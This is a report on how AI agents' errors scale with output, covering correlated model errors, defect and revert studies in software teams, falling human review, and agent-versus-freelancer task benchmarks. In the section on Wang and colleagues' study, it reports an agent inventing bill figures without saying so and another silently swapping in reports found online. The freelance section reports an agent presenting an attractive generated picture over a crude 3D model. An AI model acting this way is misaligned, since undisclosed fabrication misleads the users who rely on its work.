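The rows are not strictly comparable, because an estimate can be slightly or badly wrong, while a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. Some correlation between forecasters' errors is also unavoidable, since a surprising event makes almost everyone wrong in the same direction. Even so, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Most of these tests used single questions, so they don't show how much agents' errors overlap on long tasks.

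Correlation sharply reduces the value of extra opinions. Averaging n estimates whose errors have correlation r reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Thirty estimates from different models, correlated at r = 0.59, carry about as much information as 1.65 independent estimates, while thirty from the same model, correlated at r = 0.91, carry about as much as 1.1.

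Majority votes have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them.

Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole group fails together. Voting can't correct these errors, because no model gives the right answer. The 5.2% is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and a problem with a mistake in the answer key would also look like one that every model failed.

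Models' errors overlap partly because some questions have an especially tempting wrong option, which models may choose for different reasons. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. Among cases where at least one of two models was wrong, they measured how much more often than chance both gave the same wrong answer. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the excess was 0.17 for pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. The adjustment helps explain why models err together, but a firm deciding whether to add a second model needs the unadjusted figure, because a wrong answer does the same damage whatever led the models to choose it.

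Mixing models can still help. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models on the cooperative card game Hanabi. Four different Claude models all misread a teammate at the same time less often than copies of the strongest one (7.5% compared with 9.0%), although they were individually less accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. But a weaker model makes more errors. When Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed models in centralised teams, success fell by an average of 12.6 percentage points compared with teams made up only of the stronger model, though mixed teams that debated gained 2 points.

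### Separate jobs: the same average, a wider spread

Shared errors also matter when agents work on separate jobs. They leave the expected number of errors unchanged, but make the actual number less predictable. Suppose N pieces of work each have error rate e, and the errors in any two pieces have correlation r. Each piece contributes a variance of e(1 − e), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes r times as much. The variance of the error count is therefore

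N e(1 − e)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is the square root of this variance. With 1,000 pieces and a 1% error rate, the mean is 10 errors whatever the value of r. The standard deviation is about 3 if errors are independent and about 22 if r is 0.05.

| Pieces of work | Mean errors | Standard deviation, r = 0 | Standard deviation, r = 0.05 |
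|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 223 |

If errors are independent, the standard deviation of the number of errors grows with the square root of the number of tasks, N, so a larger firm has a steadier error rate. If the correlation between errors is r = 0.05, the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to N, and at high volumes it stays at about 2.2 times the mean.

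An error count can't fall below zero, so a mean of 10 errors a week with a standard deviation of 22 implies many weeks with few errors and a few weeks with very many. For example, a firm could have about 5 errors in each of 19 weeks and about 107 in one other week. A faulty update to a model that all the agents use, or a mistake in their shared instructions, could cause such a week. If harm grows faster than the number of errors, this pattern raises the risk of a severe failure.

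The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. The correlations measured between models are for the same question, while r is for two different pieces of work, so it should usually be much lower. It will be higher if the jobs are nearly identical, such as invoices with the same layout. At r = 0.4, the standard deviation for 1,000 pieces would be 63 errors. A firm with steady output and a steady error rate can estimate r from its own records. For example, if it produces 1,000 pieces a week with a 1% error rate, and the weekly number of errors has a standard deviation of about 10, then r is about 0.01.

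Correlation also makes audits less informative. Lijo's figure of 352 error-free drafts for an upper limit of 0.85% on the error rate assumes independent errors. If r is 0.05, those drafts carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 15%. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling work from different weeks, models and kinds of job.

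## Do defects rise as fast as output in software teams?

Software teams keep dated records of every change, so researchers can compare growth in output with growth in signs of error such as reverts, bug reports and automatic code warnings, though none of these is a full count of defects. The results imply error elasticities from about 0.6 to almost 3, depending on the sign of error and the measure of output.

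### How much output rose

The longest record comes from a company that He, Agarwal and colleagues followed from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (PRs) they merged each month within a year. The company set no limit on the use of AI tools and had many new projects, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound, not an industry average. They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 PRs, and based their estimates on the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the tools' logs, 451 of them used an AI coding tool (Cursor or Claude Code) and 113 never did.

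Early users of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly PRs before and after they started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as the target. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, where "staggered" means that people start at different times.

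The design assumes that, without AI, the new users' output would have followed the same path as their colleagues'. Their output was flat before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. The assumption could still be wrong if the keenest developers changed how they worked in the same month they took up AI.

PRs per active developer roughly doubled (2.09 times), but this increase also reflects other changes at the company. The researchers' main estimate, which controls for calendar month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue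 that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they say they are surer of its direction than its size.

AI use raised output by about 44% in repositories (where a project's code is stored) created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was about 12% and could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age itself may not explain the difference.

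Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Splitting work into smaller PRs doesn't seem to explain it either, because the number of lines changed per developer grew faster than the number of PRs. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per PR rose more than tenfold.

### Reverts

At the April 2026 level of use, reverts per developer had grown about 1.4 times and all PRs about 1.8 times. The 1.8 is higher than the main estimate of 1.46 because it comes from a model without controls for each month. In logarithms the increases are 0.36 and 0.58, so the elasticity is

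0.36 / 0.58 ≈ 0.62

(The rounded multiples give 0.57.) The share of PRs that were reverts therefore fell by about a fifth. With controls for each month, starting to use AI raised reverts by 6% and PRs by 15%. The rise in reverts was not statistically significant, so the elasticity estimate is imprecise.

He, Agarwal and colleagues also report that PRs labelled as AI-written were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts. A revert undoes earlier code, whoever wrote it, so this result does not show that AI-written code lasts longer.

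*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) came closer to measuring how long such code lasts. It covers 37,623 PRs from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Five AI agents opened 33,596 of them and people opened 4,027. Kraishan followed the merged PRs for 90 days.

| Who opened the PR | Share merged | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days | Odds of a revert relative to people (95% interval) |
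|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |

Averaged over all five agents, the revert rate is 7.7%, well below the human rate. Codex supplied three-quarters of the merged agent PRs, and without it the average is 13.0%, slightly above the human rate. A claim about "AI code" in general would therefore depend mostly on how many Codex PRs the sample contains.

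These rates compare sources of code at one time and do not measure growth, but they can be used to calculate elasticities for a hypothetical project. Suppose people merge 100 PRs a month, an agent adds 100 more, and each source keeps its revert rate from the table. If the agent is Codex, reverts would rise from 11.5 to 17.6 a month, an elasticity of about 0.6. If it is Devin, they would rise to 26, an elasticity of about 1.2.

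The example assumes that agents and people do similar work, which is doubtful. Users choose the agent and the task. Kraishan notes that they may give agents small, well-specified tasks, and a low revert rate could reflect easy tasks as much as good code. Projects also choose which PRs to merge. They merged 83% of Codex's PRs but only 43% of Copilot's, so Copilot's revert rate covers code that passed a much stricter selection, or that had less support from the project to begin with.

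The comparison with human PRs is also rough. The human PRs came from 810 projects, but at least 13,000 of the roughly 23,000 agent PRs in the revert figures came from other projects, which may have different customs about reverting. Kraishan looked for reverts by searching the later changes to each PR's most-changed file for descriptions that mentioned a revert. This method could count a revert of someone else's work on the same file against the PR.

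### Faults that reverts miss

A developer who finds a fault can write a fix instead of reverting the change. At the company with the productivity target, the number of bug-fix PRs grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than PRs overall. If each bug-fix PR represented one defect, the elasticity would be 0.96 / 0.58, or about 1.7, compared with 0.62 for reverts among the same developers over the same months.

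Neither number is the true elasticity of defects. Some fixes improve the product by repairing old faults that developers previously had no time for. The researchers also sorted PRs by title and branch name, and AI tools write clearer titles than people do, so more of the fixes could be identified. Clearer titles raise the count of new features in the same way. Measured against features, which grew 2.1 times, the elasticity of bug fixes falls to about 1.3.

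Reverts, by contrast, can understate defects. If an agent can write a fix in a few minutes, developers may patch faulty changes they would once have reverted, and the share of reverts would fall even if the code were no better. The growth in bug fixes fits this explanation but could have other causes.

He, Agarwal and colleagues also examined what developers did in the week after merging one of their PRs. Developers opened a bug-fix PR in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled PR than after another PR. They also opened a new-feature PR 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. This test misses faults that a colleague fixed or that took more than a week to appear, and it does not check whether the fix changed the same code.

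Some faults stay in the code for a long time. Liu, Widyasari and Zhao (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 GitHub repositories. They used static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, to find the problems each change introduced. Of the problems they could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. These problems include untidy code, bugs and security weaknesses, and many would never lead a team to revert the change. The figure covers only AI-written code, so it does not show whether problems that people introduce last as long.

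### Reported bugs

Teams that record bugs separately can measure defects more directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, studied the internal records of a large Chinese carmaker whose developers had adopted an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot. Using a difference-in-differences design, they found no statistically significant fall in defect density, the number of defects relative to the amount of code. If density is unchanged, defects grow in proportion to code, an elasticity of 1. But the result doesn't establish that density was unchanged, because it is also compatible with a modest change in either direction.

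Defects were more severe after the company adopted the assistant, and a count of defects does not show this. Suppose output doubles, the number of defects per unit of output stays the same, and the average defect becomes 20% more costly. The total cost of defects is then 2.4 times as large. Its elasticity with respect to output is about 1.3, while the elasticity of the defect count is exactly 1.

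The effect on defect density also depended on how developers used the assistant. Asking it questions in a chat was associated with more defects per unit of code, while accepting its line completions was associated with fewer. The defects were more severe in both cases. Developers may turn to the chat for harder problems, which would lead to more defects even if the chat caused none of them.

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) contains the most alarming figures. Faros is a vendor: it sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams, and its report recommends better controls on AI-written code. Its data come from about 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams over two years. For each team it compared the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI with the two when the most did. Bugs per developer rose 54% and merged PRs per developer rose 16.2%, which implies an elasticity of

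ln 1.54 / ln 1.162 ≈ 2.9

The result depends heavily on how output is measured. Pull requests per developer rose 16.2% and pull requests became 51.3% larger, so changed lines per developer rose by roughly 76% (1.162 × 1.513 ≈ 1.76).

| Measure of output per developer | Growth in output | Implied elasticity of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Merged PRs | 16% | 2.9 |
| Completed tasks of all kinds | 34% | 1.5 |
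| Completed large features ("epics") | 66% | 0.8 |
| Changed lines (PRs × average size) | about 76% | 0.8 |

Bugs per changed line fell by about 12%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages that may come from different sets of teams. Longer programs are also not necessarily more useful. But the estimate shows that larger PRs could account for much of the rise in bugs per PR. Faros AI raises the same possibility and plans to examine it in a later edition.

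The method also limits what the figures can show about cause. A team's heaviest AI use usually came late in the two years, so anything else that changed over that time, such as a larger product or more careful bug tracking, would also show up as an effect of AI. Faros also reported only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use. Leaving out the measures that stayed the same may make the overall picture look more dramatic than the data justify.

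### Warnings and complexity

Bug reports depend on someone noticing a fault, whereas a program can inspect every version of the code in the same way. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used such automated inspection on 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that did not, again using a staggered difference-in-differences design. The study identified adopters by a Cursor settings file in the project, which shows that somebody tried the tool but not how much the team used it.

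In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The gain disappeared after two months, but averaged 28.6% over the whole period. Static analysis warnings rose by 30.3%, and a score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 41.6%. Both stayed high after the burst of output ended.

Dividing the growth in warnings by the growth in lines added gives an elasticity of about 1.05, but the two numbers are not comparable. Lines added are counted for one month, while warnings are the total in the codebase, including those from earlier months. A project that wrote a large batch of code once and then returned to its old pace would keep the extra warnings with no lasting rise in output.

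Total code is a better denominator. In a second analysis, He, Miller and colleagues found that a 1% larger codebase had 0.85% more warnings (95% interval about 0.70% to 0.99%). Once they allowed for size, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. They conclude that Cursor increased warnings mainly by increasing the amount of code. But Cursor projects also became about 9% more complex than expected from their size and other characteristics.

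Many warnings are false alarms. Complex code is not necessarily faulty either, but it is harder to review and to change safely. Complexity could therefore raise the error rate or lower the catch rate later, and none of the measures taken soon after a merge would show this.

### Failures after release

Google's research programme DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) surveys software professionals every year about how they deliver software. The survey for its *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* drew nearly 5,000 responses. One of its measures is "software delivery instability", which Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes as how often teams must roll back or patch code after releasing it.

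People who used AI more reported both higher throughput and higher instability. In the 2024 survey, more AI use was associated with lower throughput, so the link with throughput reversed within a year while the link with instability remained (RedMonk, 2025). Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. His explanation leaves open whether instability will also improve.

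The survey results cannot easily be converted into an elasticity. Respondents describe their own work, and the analysis gives the strength of each relationship on a standardised scale, not as a number of failures. If respondents were describing the share of their releases that failed, and that share rose with throughput, the elasticity would be above 1, but the scale does not show how far above. The survey also compares different people at one time, so it cannot rule out that teams with unstable products turned to AI more eagerly.

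Google Cloud (2025) interprets the results to mean that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks good automated tests, version control and fast feedback. Nearly 40% of the survey's respondents were in groups that combined stable software with average or better speed. These groups show that fast teams can be stable, but they include respondents regardless of their AI use. In contrast, Faros AI reports that teams with strong engineering practices before AI saw the same decline in quality as everyone else. Neither result settles whether strong practices prevent these problems, because Google relies on what people say about their work and Faros relies on records without a comparison group.

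The Faros figures on production incidents are hard to use. Monthly incidents rose 57.9%, while incidents per merged PR rose 242.7%. For both to hold in the same teams, the number of merged PRs would have had to fall by more than half (1.579 / 3.427 ≈ 0.46), yet PRs per developer rose 16.2%. The two incident figures probably come from different sets of companies. Combined with the 16.2% growth in PRs per developer, the first figure implies an elasticity of incidents with respect to PRs of about 3, and the second implies about 9.

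DORA's 2026 report is about the financial return on AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a podcast summary, reports its warning that productivity dips for one to three months before it climbs. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), cites the DORA report as finding that incidents per PR rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. These figures match the Faros numbers so closely that they are probably the same data, not a second finding.

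### Less human review of each change

A fault shows up as a revert, a bug report or an incident only if the checks before release let it through. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, PR volume rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level because there were more active developers and more PRs per developer. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

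| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PRs with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| PRs with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| PRs that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| PRs with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows how many PRs went unreviewed. Of every 100 PRs in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 PRs for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but much more slowly than output.

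Such a steep fall in review can cause a much smaller rise in escaped errors. Suppose that a review with written comments catches half of all faulty PRs and that nothing else catches any. The overall catch rate then falls from about 20% to 11%, and the share of faults that escape rises from about 80% to 90%, a relative increase of only 11%. Even if such reviews caught nine in ten faulty PRs, the relative increase would be only about 25%. The increase is small because most PRs had no such review before the fall. The automated reviews may also have caught faults that people no longer looked for. The share of reverts could therefore fall while human review declined, even if reverts track defects well.

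The PRs that people reviewed took longer. After the company set its target, AI-labelled PRs took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other PRs of similar size by the same author. Among PRs with a written human comment, the slowest tenth initially took more than about 63 hours. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more PRs skipped human review, not because reviewers became faster.

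### Comparing the elasticities

The table puts the results on one scale where possible. The researchers did not report elasticities, so these are calculated from the published figures.

| Source | Sign of error | Measure of output | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Agarwal and colleagues | Reverts | PRs | 0.6 |
| Kraishan, adding Codex PRs | Reverts | Merged PRs | 0.6 |
| Faros AI (vendor) | Bugs | Changed lines | 0.8 |
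| He, Miller and colleagues | Warnings | Size of codebase | 0.85 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Defects | Amount of code | Near 1, higher if weighted by severity |
| Kraishan, adding Devin PRs | Reverts | Merged PRs | 1.2 |
| He, Agarwal and colleagues | Bug fixes | PRs | 1.7 |
| Faros AI (vendor) | Bugs | Merged PRs | 2.9 |
| Google | Reported instability | Reported throughput | No conversion possible |

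No row shows an elasticity below 0, so the total number of errors rose with output even where quality per PR improved.

Several other studies measure output or effort but don't count errors, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity. Scientific American reports data from Multitudes, another vendor of tools for tracking engineers, showing that its customers' developers merged 27.2% more PRs. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 415 practitioners, and frequent users of AI reported faster work and a heavier review burden. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity by 800 developers and found that AI users wrote and deleted much more code. The deleted code may have contained mistakes, but it may equally have belonged to old systems that developers now had time to replace.

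Much of the spread in the table comes from what each row counts. The results based on the amount of code lie between about 0.8 and 1, while those based on PRs run from 0.6 to 2.9. PRs grew larger at most of these companies, and a larger PR has more places for defects. A manager needs the figure per PR to judge whether the next PR is riskier than it used to be. Judging whether AI writes worse code than people do requires the figure per line, though this favours tools that write more lines than necessary.

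Studies that stop after 14 or 90 days will tend to find lower elasticities than longer ones, because a revert usually follows soon after a merge, while complexity can slow a team down for years. The studies also cover different generations of AI. The Cursor and Kraishan data end in the summer of 2025, before the models that developers used in 2026. Better models might lower the error rate, but field studies have not isolated their effect on errors, or even on output. He, Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure how much each new model added to productivity, but they abandoned the attempt because their method showed just as large a jump for August 2025, when no new model came out.

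In all of these studies, people chose which work to give to AI. If they start with safe and simple changes, errors grow slowly at first and faster once the agents move to harder work. A form of this selection appears at the company with the productivity target, where the gains came mainly in newer repositories. Its revert figures combine new and old code, so they give little evidence of what would happen if agents produced as much in the older systems.

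Differences in review may explain part of the gap between that company and the teams in the Faros AI data. The company replaced much of its human review with automated review, which covered 84% of its PRs by April 2026. Among the Faros teams, AI agents reviewed only 25% of PRs, and the number of PRs merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Automated review may therefore have caught a larger share of errors at the company than among the Faros teams. Testing this would require measuring defects the same way in both places, because reverts and bug reports gave very different results even within a single company.

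## On which other kinds of work are the gains large, and does quality hold?

Outside software, few firms keep records that link each piece of work to the faults people later find in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests that give agents and people the same tasks, and from a few field studies that measured both output and some aspect of quality.

### People and agents on the same tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, and gave the same tasks to four AI agents. The tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a job description and designing a logo. The freelancers were professionals in the relevant field and could use any software, including AI. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on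 Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the rest from 2025, so these agents are well behind the best of late 2026.

A program scored each piece of work against a series of checkpoints, which gives partial credit for unfinished work.

| Skill | Tasks | People | Average of four agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 4 | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% (Manus) |
| Engineering | 4 | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
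| Computation and administration | 4 | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% (Manus) |
| Writing | 2 | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
| Design | 2 | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% (ChatGPT Agent) |
| All tasks | 16 | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0% (Manus) |

The agents took 88.6% less time than the freelancers, and 88.3% less on tasks that both completed successfully. The paper's introduction gives a range of 88.3% to 96.6%, but the upper figure is the reduction in actions, not time. An agent can enter a whole file in one action, while a person types it phrase by phrase. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude (90.4% less), not including the cost of checking its work.

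Counting each missed checkpoint as an error, the error rate rises from 15.4% for people to 52.7% for agents. In the time a person takes to do one task, an agent could do 8.8 and would miss about 30 times as many checkpoints. That is an elasticity of

ln 30 / ln 8.8 ≈ 1.6

This compares two kinds of worker, not one firm before and after it adopts agents. A firm that used only the best agent for writing would do better. If that agent were also 8.8 times as fast, the elasticity would be about 1.2, but this estimate rests on two tasks, both with a fairly fixed format.

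Engineering has the widest gap, which is surprising given how much developers use agents. The tasks required agents to set up software, run scripts and start servers inside a simulated company, as well as write code. ChatGPT Agent also had trouble getting into the test's websites, probably because of security restrictions, so some of the 25% reflects a lack of access. Wang and colleagues describe the agents' computation work as mediocre, but the agents came closest to people in this area on average, because the people also made many mistakes.

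Some of the agents' errors, such as wrong totals, were harder for the recipient to notice than a missing file. One agent could not read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another failed to extract numbers from the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched for reports online instead. In data analysis, 37.5% of the agents' attempts contained wrong calculations, often because the agent had assumed something that was not in the instructions.

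### When the freelancers used AI themselves

About a quarter of the freelancers used AI tools. Those who used AI for particular steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. Those who handed the whole task to AI were 17.7% slower and spent much of their time reviewing and debugging its output.

These figures are much weaker evidence than the success rates. Three-quarters of the freelancers who used AI did so only for particular steps, so the speed-up rests on about nine people and the slowdown on about three. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues note that those who handed over everything tended to have less expertise, so they might have been slower even without it.

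A separate trial suggests how to divide the work between people and agents. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the folders. When a person fetched the files, the agent did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer and harder comparison. It tests agents on real commissions, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The set excludes work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service.

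Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the paid professional's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
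| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the last three scores come from comparisons Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. Anthropic makes the leading model, so these scores deserve more caution than the earlier ones. If they hold up, the best score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. Even so, a firm that sent every Fable 5.2 project to its clients unchecked would send unacceptable work 59% of the time.

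A failed attempt also costs money. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a spending limit of $150 per project for Fable 5. If every attempt reached the limit, each acceptable project would cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. Most attempts stayed below the limit, so the true figure is lower. Even so, the saving is much less certain than Wang and colleagues' cost per attempt suggests.

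Clients would notice many of these failures at once. Scale Labs published an analysis of failed projects in which 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. The most common problem was amateurish quality, in 45.6%, and some projects had more than one fault. Frequent obvious failures waste the client's time, but they don't necessarily lead to many undetected errors. Other faults take more effort to find. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A client would have to open the model to see this.

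The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success on the index did not fall as the human time for a project rose, and may have risen slightly, whereas METR found that agents failed more often on longer software tasks. Current agents cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The time a person needs is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed across different kinds of work, though longer projects may still be harder within one kind.

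### Ordinary office work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The evaluators applied the standards they expect of colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65%. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that neither those two newer models nor the four others tested met the standard for employees.

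The 65% is a score against a list of requirements, so it can't be compared with the 41.3% on the freelance index. An article that meets two-thirds of its requirements may be a useful draft for a colleague and still be unpublishable. A firm that plans to release the work unedited needs to know the share of pieces that meet every essential requirement, which is usually lower.

Office work also depends on files that nobody has gathered in advance. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated workspaces for five jobs, including logistics manager and researcher, containing 20,476 files in total. Agents had to find the right files and work out how they were related, such as which version was current. The best agent met about 60% of the criteria, compared with 80.7% for people working with tools. The average fell from 57.6% on easy tasks to 40.5% on hard ones. An agent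 can write a convincing summary from an obsolete file, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will not notice.

### Firms that measured output and quality

Field studies are narrower in scope, and most examine AI that helps a person or does one stage of a job. The best-known early example, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced a reply-suggestion tool that predates today's agents.

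In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) used a randomised trial with 238 doctors to test two products that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note.

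| Work | Change in output or speed | Evidence on quality | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 15% more problems solved per hour | Better for less experienced workers, slightly worse for the most skilled | The worker, before sending a reply |
| Job interviews | 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work | 17% more people still employed after 30 days | A recruiter, who assessed every interview |
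| Accounting | 55% more clients supported per week | Ledgers 12% more detailed, with no count of errors | The accountant |
| Clinical notes | 9.5% less time per note with one product, no clear change with the other | Doctors reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies | The doctor, who was responsible for the final note |

The interview experiment gives the best evidence that quality held. The number of people who started work rose by 18%, and the number still there after 30 days rose by 17%. Almost the same share of new starters stayed, so early departures grew roughly in proportion to hiring, an elasticity near 1. However, 30 days is a short time to judge a new employee, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

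Accountants who used AI supported more clients than those who didn't, but this result is harder to interpret because the more productive accountants may have been the ones who chose to use AI. More detail makes a ledger more useful if the entries are right, but it isn't evidence that they are.

A person remained responsible for the result in all four settings, and the gains were far smaller than the almost ninefold speedup in Wang and colleagues' test. Human checking may explain the smaller gains, but so may the differences in tasks and tools. None of these studies shows that quality would hold if people used the agents' work without checking it.

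Some of the checking and repair may also fall to people outside the firm. In a survey of digital freelancers, PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found that 36.6% had been asked to fix or finish work produced by AI. Because this is a share of freelancers, it doesn't measure how often AI-produced work contains errors. It suggests that a client's own records could miss part of the cost of repair.

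### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Courts in many countries have since found similar inventions in other filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of these court decisions, which had several hundred entries by the end of 2025.

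The list shows that these errors get through, sometimes in the work of qualified professionals, but the error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Five hundred cases would be an error rate of 0.5% among 100,000 such filings and 0.005% among ten million.

Growth in the list is just as ambiguous. If AI-assisted filings doubled and judges and opposing lawyers, now alert to the problem, caught twice the share of invented citations, known cases would quadruple with no change in the error rate. The list also leaves out invented citations that a lawyer quietly withdrew before the court dealt with them.

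As with pull requests, estimating the rate would require auditing a random sample of filings, including some from before 2022 to show how many wrong citations lawyers produced without AI.

### What the large-gain tasks have in common

Clear instructions can help an agent that doesn't know how to approach a task, but they don't supply a missing ability. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent a description of how people had worked through the scanned bills, it read them one at a time and completed the task correctly. A similar description did not help the agent that was stuck in the folders, because it already knew what to do and couldn't do it. Every project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a written brief and the necessary files, yet even the best agent fails most of the projects.

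Wang and colleagues put more weight on whether a program can do the steps. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, including slides and logos. The researchers therefore recommend giving agents work that code can do reliably, such as cleaning a large spreadsheet, and leaving people the steps that depend on sight, such as reading bills. Their explanation fits the fabricated bill figures but not the scores in their own table, where engineering, the most programmable of the five skills, scored lowest and writing scored highest. It also doesn't fit job interviews, which are not a programming task.

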